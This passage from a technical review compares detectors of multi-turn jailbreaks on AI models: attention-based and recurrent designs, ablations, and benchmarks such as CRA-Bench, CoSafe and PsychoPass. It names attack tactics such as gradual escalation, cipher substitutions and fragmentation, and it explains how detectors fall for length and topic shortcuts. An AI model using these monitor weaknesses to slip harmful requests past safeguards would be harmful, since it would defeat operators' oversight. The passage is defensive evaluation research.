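Three learned matrices convert each vector s into a query q, a key k and a value v, and d is the length of the queries and keys. The weight aᵢⱼ is high when the query of message i matches the key of message j. Suppose the assistant model refuses a request in message 4, and the user returns to the subject in message 9 with an innocent-sounding question. The original vector of message 9 doesn't contain information about the refusal, but self-attention can add it. Because the attention is bidirectional, it can also add information from message 9 to the vector of message 4.

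A summary vector loses some of the message's wording, so each layer also performs cross-attention. This applies the same formula, with queries from the conversation-level vectors and keys and values from the token vectors of all messages. The network can then use a revealing phrase that the summary obscured. After four layers, the detector takes a learned weighted average of the message vectors, adds it to the vector that holds evidence about the whole conversation, and converts the sum into a probability.

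The upper level adds few comparisons. Self-attention among 25 vectors takes 625 comparisons per layer, and cross-attention from 25 vectors to 6,144 tokens takes 153,600. Together they are about a tenth of the 1.6 million comparisons each encoder layer makes when it processes 24 full messages separately.

### What each step of the ablation isolates

Hu and colleagues tested four versions on the same 14,038 conversations, with the same type of encoder and an alarm threshold of 0.5. The last two columns convert their percentages into counts, using the 5,856 attacks and 8,182 harmless conversations in the test set.

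| Version | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.960 | 75.56% | 4.62% | 1,431 | 378 |
| Cross-attention only | 0.967 | 78.30% | 2.96% | 1,271 | 242 |
| Self-attention only | 0.980 | 90.76% | 5.08% | 541 | 416 |
| Both | 0.987 | 92.06% | 2.82% | 465 | 231 |

Mean pooling replaces the upper level with a linear classifier applied to the average of the summary vectors. The average doesn't depend on message order and weights every message equally. An attention layer can weight messages unequally, much as DeepContext's encoder weights tokens.

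Replacing mean pooling with self-attention caught 890 more attacks and raised 38 more false alarms. A better threshold for mean pooling probably wouldn't close this gap, because AUROC also rose. Hu and colleagues conclude that attention, and not the encoder alone, is the main reason for the detector's good results. However, the replacement changes several things at once. The self-attention version can weight messages unequally, relate them to each other and use their order, and its published dimensions imply over 20 million extra parameters.

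Comparing the cross-attention version with the full model isolates the effect of self-attention more cleanly. Hu and colleagues describe switching off only self-attention, so the cross-attention version presumably kept the position vectors, the four layers and the final weighted average. It still missed 1,271 attacks. The full model missed 806 fewer, at almost the same false-positive rate. This is the best evidence in the study that a detector benefits from relating turns to each other as well as picking out suspicious words.

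Adding cross-attention to self-attention mainly reduced false alarms, from 416 to 231. Hu and colleagues explain that self-attention alone also reacts to harmless instructional conversations, whose structure can resemble an escalating attack. Access to the exact words could help the network distinguish the two. This explanation is plausible, but Hu and colleagues don't break down the false alarms by conversation type.

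Small differences between versions may be noise, because the paper gives one result per version and no estimate of how much a repeated training run would vary. A second experiment varied the number of layers:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.33% | 91.27% | 89.81% | 92.06% | 91.46% |
| False-positive rate | 2.98% | 2.75% | 2.55% | 2.82% | 2.93% |

Recall rises and falls as layers are added, which suggests that chance in training can move it by about a point. The 1.3-point gain in recall from cross-attention is therefore uncertain. The drop in the false-positive rate from 5.08% to 2.82% is much larger than the range across depths, so it is probably real. A single layer gets within two points of the best recall, so most of the advantage over mean pooling doesn't depend on a deep network. These results come from the test set, and if Hu and colleagues used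 them to choose four layers, the final score is slightly too high.

Hu and colleagues also measured the network's self-attention weights on 500 jailbreaks and 500 harmless conversations. In the harmless ones, the first three messages received about 40% of the weight. In the jailbreaks the weight was spread more evenly, and at message 14 it was 2.7 times as high as in the harmless conversations. They interpret this as a learned escalation detector. But they don't say whether the two groups had the same lengths, and message 14 can receive weight only in conversations long enough to contain it. Deleting individual messages and measuring how much the score changes would be a more direct test.

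### How much of the lead over Claude comes from combining turns

The ablation helps to explain why the Zscaler detector outperforms Claude Opus 4.7, with an F1 for jailbreaks of 0.94 against 0.84. With mean pooling, the detector has a recall of 75.56%, a precision of 92.13% and an F1 of 0.83. A small encoder trained for the task therefore roughly equals Claude on this test even when the detector only averages the turn embeddings, and the detector's lead comes from the upper level.

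The test favours the trained detector in a way that the ablation can't correct. Of the 5,856 attacks, 3,211 (55%) come from seven sources that Hu and colleagues generated themselves:

| Generated attacks in the test set | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Gradual escalation, two sources | 1,293 |
| Sudden insertion, two sources | 729 |
| Context narrowing | 469 |
| Technical questions that escalate | 402 |
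| Prompt injection | 318 |

The training set has categories for the same tactics. Even after exact matches are removed, a detector can learn a generator's typical phrasing or pacing from conversations that share no complete message with the test set. Hu and colleagues call the evaluation out-of-distribution, meaning that the test data differ in kind from the training data, but that seems doubtful for more than half of the attacks.

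The published figures limit how much this can matter. The detector caught about 5,391 attacks in all, so even if it caught every generated one, it caught at least 2,180 of the 2,645 attacks from outside sources, a recall of 82%. That is higher than Claude's overall recall of 78.3%, but Hu and colleagues don't report Claude's recall on the outside attacks alone, which could be higher or lower.

Claude may also have applied a different definition of a jailbreak. The trained detector could learn from its training examples how labelling differed between sources, while Claude relied on its instructions, which the paper doesn't reproduce.

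### The same detector with and without history

Qiu and Li changed the input instead of the network. Their detector converts a text into one embedding and compares it with prototypes, which are the centres of clusters of harmful and harmless training examples. If d_h is the distance to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b the distance to the nearest harmless one, the risk score is

p = exp(−d_h / T) / [exp(−d_h / T) + exp(−d_b / T)].

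The temperature T controls how sharply the score responds to a difference in distance. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.5 with a temperature of 0.3 give a score of 0.73. The detector has no trained classifier on top of the encoder, so the result depends directly on where the text lies among the prototypes.

Qiu and Li replayed 896 conversations, of which 568 were attacks and 328 were harmless. The published percentages alone would also fit a set a quarter of that size. At each turn, they scored either the current user message or all user messages so far, using the same encoder, prototypes and threshold for both. They flagged a conversation if any turn raised an alarm.

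| | Current message only | All user messages so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, of 568 | 36 (6.3%) | 24 (4.2%) |
| All harmless conversations flagged, of 328 | 168 (51.2%) | 72 (22.0%) |
| Fully harmless, of 168 | 48 (28.6%) | 0 |
| Harmless aim but harmful-sounding words, of 160 | 120 (75.0%) | 72 (45.0%) |

Using the conversation history removed every false alarm on the fully harmless conversations. The remaining false alarms all involved users with harmless aims who used harmful-sounding language, and the detector still flagged almost half of these users. Their earlier messages often repeat the alarming vocabulary, so more context may not be enough to prevent these false alarms.

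The benefit was fairly consistent across versions of the encoder. Qiu and Li saved the encoder after its initial training and after each of five rounds of refinement. The initial version flagged every conversation, with or without history. History reduced false alarms and raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points for all five refined versions. It also reduced the rate of missed attacks for three of these versions but increased that rate for the other two, in one case from 1.4% to 4.2%.

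Part of the improvement may come from a better match with the detector's threshold. Qiu and Li chose it using complete prompts, in which the user gives all the instructions at once. The accumulated messages come to resemble such a prompt, while a single message is only a fragment of one. A threshold chosen for single messages might have produced fewer false alarms even without any history.

The experiment does not test ways of combining turn embeddings either, because the detector re-encodes the accumulated messages as one text. It does show that the earlier messages contain useful evidence, at least for these attacks, which rely on word-substitution ciphers, so a detector that discards that evidence is at a disadvantage.

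### Rereading stored turns or compressing them once

A GRU and the Zscaler network differ mainly in when they process an early message. The Zscaler network stores the vectors of earlier messages and runs its attention layers over all of them again at every new turn, so message 9 can change how much weight message 2 receives. A GRU processes message 2 once, before later messages arrive, so it can combine message 9 only with what its state retains of message 2.

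Cipher attacks show why the way of combining turns could matter. Suppose a user defines a few word substitutions in message 2 and uses them in message 9. Cross-attention can access the exact definitions when it processes message 9, whereas a GRU must have kept them in its state through the six messages in between, even though they looked unimportant when they arrived.

Storing the turns takes more memory, but not necessarily much more. The sizes below assume two bytes per number, 24 messages of 256 tokens for the Zscaler network, and three layers of 2,048 numbers for DeepContext's GRU.

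| What the detector stores | Numbers | Memory per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GRU state | 6,144 | 12 KB |
| Summary vectors for self-attention | 18,432 | 37 KB |
| Token vectors for cross-attention | 4.7 million | 9.4 MB |

Keeping the summary vectors takes only three times as much memory as the GRU state, so for conversations of this length, memory is a weak reason to choose a GRU over self-attention. Cross-attention needs the token vectors, which take 768 times as much memory as the GRU state. An operator could avoid storing them by keeping the text and encoding it again at every turn, but this takes more computation. Whether the lower false-positive rate justifies the extra memory or computation depends on the service.

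A GRU is easier to train with a label at each turn because it scores every prefix of a conversation in a single pass, so the extra labels add almost no computation. A bidirectional network has to run its upper level separately for each prefix, because otherwise later messages would leak into earlier scores. Hu and colleagues trained only on whole-conversation labels and published results only for finished conversations, so the number of false alarms their network would raise if it scored every turn of a live conversation is unknown.

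A direct test would compare a GRU, an LSTM, self-attention and mean pooling on the same turn embeddings and training data. No published study of jailbreak detection seems to have done this. The closest available evidence comes from research on conversational derailment, which predicts whether an online discussion between people will end in a personal attack.

### What a recurrent state adds in derailment forecasting

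*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduced CRAFT, a recurrent model for this task. One GRU processes each comment word by word, and its final state is the comment's embedding. A second GRU takes these embeddings in order, as DeepContext's does, and a small classifier uses its state after each comment to estimate the probability that the discussion will derail.

Labelled discussions were scarce, so the researchers first trained the two GRUs to generate the next reply. They used a million unlabelled discussions from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and over 600,000 from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Then they trained the whole model on the labelled data. Without the first stage, the model did no better than guessing. A recurrent network trained from scratch may therefore need far more conversations than a typical labelled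 set contains.

They also tested a version whose second GRU had no memory, so each prediction used only the latest comment. In another experiment, they shuffled the order of comments during training and testing. Half of the discussions in each dataset derail, so guessing is 50% accurate.

| Version | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Accuracy, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier comments | 64.9% | 57.7% |
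| Memory, but comments in random order | 65% | 59.5% |
| Memory and original order | 66.5% | 63.4% |

Memory added 5.7 points on Reddit, but only 1.6 on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia gain is about 13 of the roughly 840 test discussions, few enough to be chance. The Reddit gain is about 78 of 1,370, and the model caught more derailments there while raising fewer false alarms. Most of the Reddit gain disappeared when the comments were in random order, so the GRU seems to have used the order of the comments as well as their combined content. But shuffling also makes it harder to learn from predicting replies, which may account for part of the loss.

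In a further check, the researchers left the trained CRAFT model unchanged and, for each discussion it had flagged, shuffled the comments before the one that triggered the alarm. The alarm disappeared in about a fifth of cases on Wikipedia and 12% on Reddit, so the order of the earlier comments usually made no difference to the verdict. The same check would be easy to run on DeepContext and would show how often its alarms depend on the order of the conversation.

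### CRAFT against later transformers

Early comparisons found little difference between CRAFT and BERT. In *Conversation Derailment Forecasting with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), BERT's accuracy was 0.3 points higher than CRAFT's on Wikipedia and 1.5 points higher on Reddit. A larger study, *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025), tested CRAFT and 12 transformers under the same conditions. The Reddit dataset had grown to 19,578 discussions by then. The transformers read the discussion to date as a single text. The table shows results for CRAFT and four of the transformers, averaged over five training runs.

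| Model | Accuracy, one alarm at any comment counts | False-positive rate | Accuracy, only the last score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 39.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 36.1% | 70.2% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 36.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 34.2% | 72.8% |

CRAFT came last under the usual rule, which counts an alarm at any comment as a prediction of derailment. But the other models differ from CRAFT in encoder, size and training text, as well as in how they combine comments. Another test helps separate these causes. When Tran and colleagues gave DeBERTaV3-large only the latest comment at each step, its accuracy fell by only one point, to 67.9%, which was still five points above CRAFT's. CRAFT's lower accuracy is therefore probably due more to its weaker encoder than to recurrence.

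The last column of the table comes from a measure that Tran and colleagues call forecast recovery. It is the share of test discussions in which a model correctly withdraws an earlier alarm by the end, minus the share in which it withdraws one incorrectly. They prove that this equals the accuracy of the final score minus the accuracy under the any-comment rule. CRAFT had the highest recovery, at 4.9 points, so its accuracy rises to 67.7% when only the last score counts, slightly ahead of BERT-base and within about two and a half points of DeBERTaV3-large.

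A recurrent state can thus recover from a false alarm, but this doesn't help if the system has already acted. A jailbreak detector that blocks a conversation at the first alarm follows the any-comment rule, under which CRAFT did worst. An operator could instead use early alarms only to increase monitoring, and block only when scores stay high. However, CRAFT's recovery on Wikipedia was only 0.4 points, lower than that of several transformers, so recurrent networks don't always recover well.

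*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) includes a comparison of models that use the same encoder, RoBERTa-large. One version encodes the whole discussion as one text. Another encodes each comment separately and passes the results to a two-layer Transformer, much like the Zscaler design without cross-attention. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Guessing would score 50.

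| Model | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 63.6 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, one text | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, separate comments with self-attention | 65.4 | 66.9 |

With the same encoder, the separate-comment version did slightly better on both datasets, though the one-text version was slightly ahead on F1 averaged over both classes. Encoding turns separately therefore seems to lose little accuracy here, which supports the approach of both DeepContext and Zscaler. CRAFT was close to the others on Wikipedia and about four points behind on Reddit. Yuan and colleagues point out that CRAFT was pretrained on much less text, so this gap can't be attributed to recurrence alone.

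They also built a GRU model that received, instead of text embeddings, the probability that each comment performs each of 51 speech acts, such as criticising or agreeing. It scored 62.8 on Wikipedia and 65.0 on Reddit, below the version with self-attention over text embeddings. But when they trained both models on Wikipedia and tested them on GitHub discussions, the GRU model scored 56.6 and the self-attention version scored 41.2. Guessing would score about 23. What the network receives from each turn can evidently matter more than how it combines the turns. A compact description of what a message does may transfer to new subjects better than an embedding of its wording, though nobody seems to have tested this with a GRU for jailbreaks.

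These results are uncertain evidence about jailbreak detectors. A jailbreak attacker may design each turn to look harmless, while people in a derailing discussion usually get angry without planning to. The relations between turns could therefore matter more in a jailbreak than in an argument between editors. Derailment forecasting also predicts a personal attack that hasn't happened yet, and the best accuracy is only about 70%, so noise may hide differences between designs.

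The discussions are also short. The training sets that Yuan and colleagues used have a median of five comments, which hardly tests whether a GRU forgets early evidence. But the Wikipedia and Reddit datasets pair each derailed discussion with a civil one on the same topic and of similar length, so a model can't score well on them by counting comments or recognising a sensitive subject. The jailbreak datasets used for DeepContext and the Zscaler detector lack such strict pairing.

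## Shortcuts from conversation length and topic

Conversation length and topic are of little use for detecting attacks in deployment, because harmless users also hold long conversations and ask about sensitive subjects. When attacks and harmless examples differ in length, this length confound makes a score that only tracks length appear to detect attacks.

### How a recurrent network counts turns

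A GRU can count with a single entry of its state. Suppose training gives that entry a large bias, so that its candidate value is close to 1 whatever the message contains, and holds its update gate at 0.1. Starting from zero, the entry after turn t is

hₜ = 0.9 × hₜ₋₁ + 0.1 = 1 − 0.9ᵗ.

The entry reaches 0.34 after four turns and 0.52 after seven, so an alarm set at 0.5 goes off at turn 7 in every conversation. It can't exceed 1 and barely changes after a few dozen turns, but most test conversations are shorter than that.

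A recurrent model can learn to use conversation length as a shortcut when the attacks in its training data are longer than the harmless conversations. If every attack has seven turns and every harmless conversation has four, a model that raises its score at the fifth turn makes no mistakes on that data. In real use, it would flag every conversation that reaches a fifth turn.

Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022), in *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, showed that recurrent networks do learn to classify sequences by their length. Their network for identifying catastrophic insurance claims relied mainly on the number of documents in the file, about 300 for catastrophic claims and 50 for the others. To isolate the effect, they trained an LSTM on sequences of random vectors, which contain no information except their length. The middle column below shows the best accuracy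 possible from length alone, calculated from the overlap between the two classes' length distributions.

| Overlap in length | Best possible accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 71% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The LSTM did not use a small difference in length but used larger ones almost fully. In the 50% case, the average lengths were 10 and 13.

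LSTMs can also learn to rely on length when trained on real text. Baillargeon and colleagues trained one to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, using only negative reviews of at least 90 tokens and positive reviews of at most 79. It correctly classified every test review that followed the same length pattern, but its accuracy on short negative and long positive reviews was 7%. When the researchers cut the long positive reviews and lengthened the short negative ones by repeating their text, accuracy on these reviews rose to 90.4%. The edits hardly changed the wording, so the network had been using length to classify the reviews.

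Dropout on the inputs did not help, even at a rate of 75%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, raised accuracy on the reversed lengths from 7% to 63.9%, but an LSTM trained on all the reviews reached 94.1%. DeepContext uses dropout and an optimiser that supports weight decay, but Albrethsen and colleagues don't publish a weight-decay setting. The LSTM results also don't transfer exactly to a GRU, although a GRU has everything the toy counter above needs.

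### PsychoPass and the eight-turn limit

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, June 2026) indicates how large the effect can be. The study generated 7,525 attacks with Crescendo, an automated method that escalates step by step and retries after refusals. One language model played the attacker against four assistant models, and another judged after each exchange whether the attack had succeeded. Each attack stopped at its first success or after eight exchanges, and 69.6% succeeded.

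The aim was to predict success from the shape of the conversation. Ozmen and Majumdar converted every message into a vector, either from word frequencies or with a large embedding model, and treated the conversation as a path through the vectors v₁ to v_N. They summarised the path in features such as its total length,

L = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖v_N − v_{N−1}‖,

and gave these to two standard classifiers without any recurrence. AUROC was 0.991, whether or not the classifiers also received the number of turns.

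The result came almost entirely from the stopping rule. Failed attacks always ran to eight exchanges, while successful ones took 3.3 on average. Removing the turn count made no difference because L contains nearly the same information. An attack with eight exchanges has 15 steps between messages, and one with three has five. Unlike in the earlier example, a long conversation here meant a failed attack, so a detector that learned this rule would become less likely to flag a conversation as the attacker persisted.

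To remove the confound, Ozmen and Majumdar kept the 2,926 attacks that lasted at least six exchanges and cut them all to six. AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the encoder and classifier. Classifiers using word frequencies did as well as those using the large embedding model.

These figures measure how well the classifiers separate successful attacks from failed ones, though an operator may want to flag both. The study includes no harmless conversations, so it doesn't show how often such a detector would flag ordinary users.

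Cutting by length also removed 88% of the successful attacks, the ones that worked quickly, but kept nearly all the failures. About 641 of the 2,926 attacks in the six-exchange test succeeded, compared with about 5,240 successes in the full set.

The researchers then removed exchanges from the end to see how early the signal appears. The table compares logistic regression on the word-frequency features with Llama Guard 4.

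| Exchanges kept | AUROC, path features | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

Some feature of the first two exchanges weakly predicts the outcome. Ozmen and Majumdar conclude that a monitor could flag jailbreaks in progress while content filters perform at chance. But every conversation in this test was an attack, so a guard that gave them all the same high score would have an AUROC of 0.5. Llama Guard is meant to recognise harmful content, not to forecast whether an attack will work. The path classifier, unlike Llama Guard, was also trained on attacks from the same generator.

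### Do the proofs support the early-warning claim?

Ozmen and Majumdar add three theoretical results. The first splits the features into a length part and a shape part and assumes that, within each class, both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. Let d be the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and d² = d²_length + d²_shape,

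where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives d = 3.35, and 0.700 gives d_shape = 0.74. Subtracting the squares leaves d_length = 3.27, from which they conclude that length accounts for 95.1% of the squared separation.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't predict the drop in AUROC, contrary to the paper's claim, because the calculation uses both AUROCs as inputs. The assumptions also fit the data badly. All failed attacks have exactly eight exchanges, so their lengths are not normally distributed, and the shape value comes only from the slow attacks. Length clearly dominates, but the 95.1% figure is too precise.

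The second result bounds the classification error when a feature's averages differ by Δ and its spread is σ:

error ≤ exp(−Δ² / 8σ²).

Ozmen and Majumdar use the bound to explain why a short prefix is enough. At the measured separation of 0.74, the bound on the error is 0.93, while a coin toss has an error of 0.5. The bound would fall below 0.5 only if the separation exceeded 2.35, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95. The published formula for the shortest sufficient prefix also takes the square root of a negative number for any permitted error below 1, apparently because it has log ε where the derivation requires log(1/ε). Even the corrected formula would not apply to a signal this weak.

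The third result is that two encoders give the same AUROC if they rank all conversations in the same order on every feature. This holds for classifiers that use only those ranks, but the paper doesn't measure whether the two encoders meet the condition. Different features mattered under each encoder, which suggests that the encoders don't meet it. The proof also has a gap for logistic regression. It requires the features to vary in the same way within each class under both encoders, but doesn't account for the differences between the class averages, which also determine the weights.

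The early-warning claim therefore depends only on the experiment. Ozmen and Majumdar's practical advice is sounder. They recommend reporting results with and without equal conversation lengths and treating the gap as a measure of the length confound.

### CoSafe and a perfect score from turn count

The CoSafe rollouts, a public set of 1,800 conversations used in the study by Mishra and colleagues, are a more extreme case. In this set, 750 conversations escalate gradually and 1,050 serve as the comparison class. Every escalating conversation has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so turn count alone separates the two classes with an AUROC of 1.0.

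A weighted sum of the three signals that Mishra and colleagues track scored 0.9999 on this set. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.659 when judging the full transcripts. A likely reason is that many of the comparison conversations are blunt single-message attacks, which a system that evaluates content should also rate as dangerous.

When Mishra and colleagues replaced the comparison class with 132 harmless three-message chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, the weighted sum's score fell from 0.9999 to 0.083. The sum now ranked most harmless chats above most attacks. One of its signals measures how far a conversation drifts from its opening subject, and ordinary users changed the subject more than the attackers did.

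### CRA-Bench and its harmless twins

Mishra and colleagues then built CRA-Bench, in which all conversations have eight user messages. The first version has 600 attacks and 600 harmless twins, which a program assembled from templates on matching topics. It covers three kinds of attack:

- fragmentation, which splits a prohibited request into innocent parts
- conditioning, which wears down refusals
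- aggregation, which collects individually harmless facts about a person or organisation.

A second version adds eight paraphrases of each template, written by GPT-4o-mini. An extended set of 2,000 conversations also includes attacks that use an invented persona and attacks hidden among long harmless messages.

The detector, CRA-Net, uses a recurrent network (a GRU). Instead of a turn embedding, the GRU receives eight numbers at each turn: subject drift, accumulated sensitive information, the trend in refusals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned entities, a refusal probability and a score from an ordinary moderation filter. Mishra and colleagues describe two layers of 128 units and about 52,000 weights, but two such layers would need about 150,000 weights. The reported total fits a single layer.

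CRA-Net receives the turn number as an input, so it can use conversation length as a shortcut without learning to count turns. Mishra and colleagues therefore train it against shortcuts with gradient reversal. A small extra network, the adversary, is trained to predict length from the GRU's hidden state. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to improve this prediction and the GRU's weights to make it worse. If this works, the hidden state loses information about length but keeps information about risk. A variant, CRA-Net DA, adds a second adversary that is trained to identify the kind of attack, so that the GRU can't rely on features specific to one kind.

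The table gives results for the three-attack versions. Each false-positive rate is measured at a threshold set to catch 90% of the attacks in a separate validation set.

| Model | AUROC, original | False-positive rate, original | AUROC, paraphrased | False-positive rate, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length adversary | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| No adversary | 0.881 | 45.0% | 0.931 | 24.2% |
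| Length and attack-type adversaries (DA) | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| Length adversary, drift as the only signal | 1.000 | 100% | 0.729 | 71.7% |
| No recurrence, highest value of each feature | 0.787 | 60.8% | 0.799 | 71.7% |

The last row shows a small network without memory. Even without an adversary, the GRU did better by 0.09 and 0.13 on the two versions, so the sequence seems to contain information that the highest values do not capture. This is some evidence for recurrence, although averages over the turns might have closed part of the gap.

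The length adversary raised AUROC by 0.11 on the original version and lowered it by 0.10 on the paraphrased one. All conversations in both versions have the same number of user messages, so there was no difference in total length for the adversary to remove. It may have acted as a general regularizer, or the changes may be due to chance. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the test conversations, so they don't include variation between training runs. The ablation therefore can't show that gradient reversal removes a length confound.

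CRA-Net DA had the same AUROC on both versions, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that paraphrase doesn't affect its representation. But they retrained it for the paraphrased version, and the training and test conversations draw on the same pool of paraphrases, so the test doesn't show how it performs on wording that wasn't in its training data.

### What the twins leave uncontrolled

Equal length and similar topics don't prevent every shortcut. On the original CRA-Bench, the highest subject drift in a conversation had an AUROC of 0.992 for fragmentation, 1.000 for conditioning and 0.000 for aggregation. An AUROC of 0.000 means every harmless twin drifted further than every aggregation attack, so drift still separates the two classes perfectly, but in the opposite direction. Over all three kinds of attack, drift scored only 0.553 because the directions cancel out. A network could do well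 by recognising the kind of attack and then treating either high or low drift as the sign of an attack, which would help to explain why CRA-Net often fails on kinds of attack left out of its training.

The templates also give harmless and attack conversations different subjects, and a model can learn this difference without learning anything about misuse. Harmless aggregation conversations ask about public historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attacks use fictional names. Mishra and colleagues found that name-recognition software detected the famous names more often, which made the harmless conversations look more sensitive than their attack counterparts.

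Repeated messages are another problem. The original version's 9,600 user messages include only 1,197 distinct ones, and the most common appears 200 times. Mishra and colleagues split the data by conversation, so the same message can appear in both the training and test sets. Paraphrasing raised the number of distinct messages to 3,359.

The benchmark may also be easy for any system that reads the text. GPT-4o-mini separated the classes perfectly on both versions. On the extended set, small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard reached 0.996 and 0.992 without training on CRA-Bench. High scores here are therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle subtle attacks.

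The harmless half of the extended benchmark consists of twins of the attacks, so it contains no ordinary conversations. At thresholds set on this benchmark, CRA-Net flagged 80% of 1,000 ShareGPT chats and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. Mishra and colleagues then reset the thresholds using ShareGPT. They report that raising the DA threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 eliminated the false alarms and increased the share of attacks caught from 90% to 100%. Raising a model's threshold can't make it catch more attacks, so the 90% and 100% figures can't both describe the same model on the same test set.

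### Transfer to human conversations

To test CRA-Net on other data, Mishra and colleagues combined the 750 escalating CoSafe conversations, which they describe as written by people, with 222 harmless ShareGPT chats. Every conversation has three user messages. They had trained the two versions of CRA-Net only on CRA-Bench, and they ran the guard models as supplied.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
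|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 0.890–0.943 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 | 0.903–0.953 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion weights | 0.695 | 0.643–0.741 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion weights | 0.997 | 0.989–1.000 |

CRA-Net clearly beat Llama Guard 3, but Qwen3Guard did better than both. Mishra and colleagues argue that CRA-Net is still useful because it gives a score at every turn and its own network runs in milliseconds. Calculating its input signals takes longer, about 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation.

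CRA-Net's ranking of chats, which AUROC measures, carried over to the new data much better than its threshold did. At the threshold chosen on CRA-Bench, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks, about 155 of 750, and raised about four false alarms. A new threshold that catches 90% of the attacks would flag 16.2% of the harmless chats.

The ranking may depend on a shortcut. Turn count can't separate the classes, but all the attacks come from one collection and all the harmless chats from another. Replies in the two collections may differ in length, and reply length is one of CRA-Net's eight inputs. Mishra and colleagues don't report how well reply length alone would separate the classes. Harmless conversations from the same source as the attacks would make a stronger test.

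### Turn counts in the DeepContext test

DeepContext's test set has several of the same weaknesses. Jailbreaks have a median length of 7 turns, compared with 4 for harmless conversations. The longest jailbreak has 49 turns and the longest harmless conversation has 18, so every conversation with more than 18 turns is an attack. The two classes also come from different datasets. Albrethsen and colleagues chose harmless conversations that tend to cause false alarms, such as those about calling software tools, but these are difficult because of their format and don't necessarily cover the same subjects as the attacks.

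A shortcut based on counting turns would favour DeepContext over the four language models in the comparison. Those models received only the last five turns, so they couldn't distinguish turn 6 from turn 16, whereas DeepContext's state can carry a count through the whole conversation.

Length can also help a detector that doesn't count turns, because every extra turn is another chance to raise an alarm. Any detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of turns would flag 30% of seven-turn conversations and 19% of four-turn ones.

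The published figures rule out the simplest explanation, that DeepContext only counts turns. An alarm that always goes off by turn 4 would flag at least half of the harmless conversations. To keep the false-positive rate near DeepContext's 3.5%, a detector that only counted turns would have to wait until at least turn 5, so its mean turns to detection would be 5 or more. DeepContext's mean was 4.24. This comparison assumes that the paper counts turns the same way throughout. DeepContext's strong result on single messages also shows that it uses content.

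DeepContext could still use conversation length as a partial shortcut. The turn count could raise every score slightly, enough to push a borderline attack over the threshold at turn 9, while most harmless conversations end before the increase matters. Published results neither show nor rule out that this happens.

### Checks that would settle it

The simplest check is a turn-count baseline, which uses the number of turns as the score. An AUROC near 0.5 would largely rule out length as a shortcut, but calculating it requires the full distribution of conversation lengths, which the paper doesn't include. The baseline could be competitive, since at least 105 of the 210 jailbreaks have seven or more turns. If one in ten harmless conversations were that long, flagging every conversation that reaches turn 7 would give an F1 of about 0.53, slightly above the 0.51 of Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

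Length matching measures what remains once the count is useless. One method compares each attack only with harmless conversations of the same length:

matched AUROC = Σₙ wₙ × Pr(attack scores higher | both have n turns),

where wₙ is the share of attacks with n turns among those that have a harmless match. This uses the existing scores and avoids cutting attacks before their harmful part. But attacks longer than 18 turns have no match in DeepContext's test, and the estimates for lengths with few harmless examples would be very uncertain. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* applies a rougher version by reporting results separately for conversations of seven or more user turns. A one-turn window still had a higher AUROC than the full history there, 0.862 against 0.741, so its advantage wasn't limited to short conversations.

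A more direct test would extend many harmless conversations with ordinary messages and record the score after each message. If the score keeps rising regardless of what the messages contain, the network is probably using the number of turns. This adapts the random-vector experiment to a trained detector and requires no retraining.

Shuffling the turns, as Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil did with CRAFT, would test whether DeepContext uses their order, but it can't rule out a length confound because the number of turns stays the same. Recall might also fall only because the shuffled conversations are too unlike the training data. Leaving the last turn in place would reduce that problem.

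Topic-matched hard negatives are the most laborious check, because someone has to create or find them and then read them. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports that a manual check found jailbreak templates and other suspicious text in its supposedly harmless WildChat sample. If a detector correctly flagged such conversations, they would be counted as false alarms.

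## What theory says about spreading a signal over more turns

Spreading a harmful aim over more turns can weaken a recurrent detector, either because the hidden state loses early evidence before later evidence arrives or because each turn carries too little evidence to stand out from ordinary conversation. A GRU can learn to avoid much of the memory loss. Whether spreading reduces the total evidence in the conversation is a harder question, because no detector can recover evidence that isn't there.

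### How fast an early message fades

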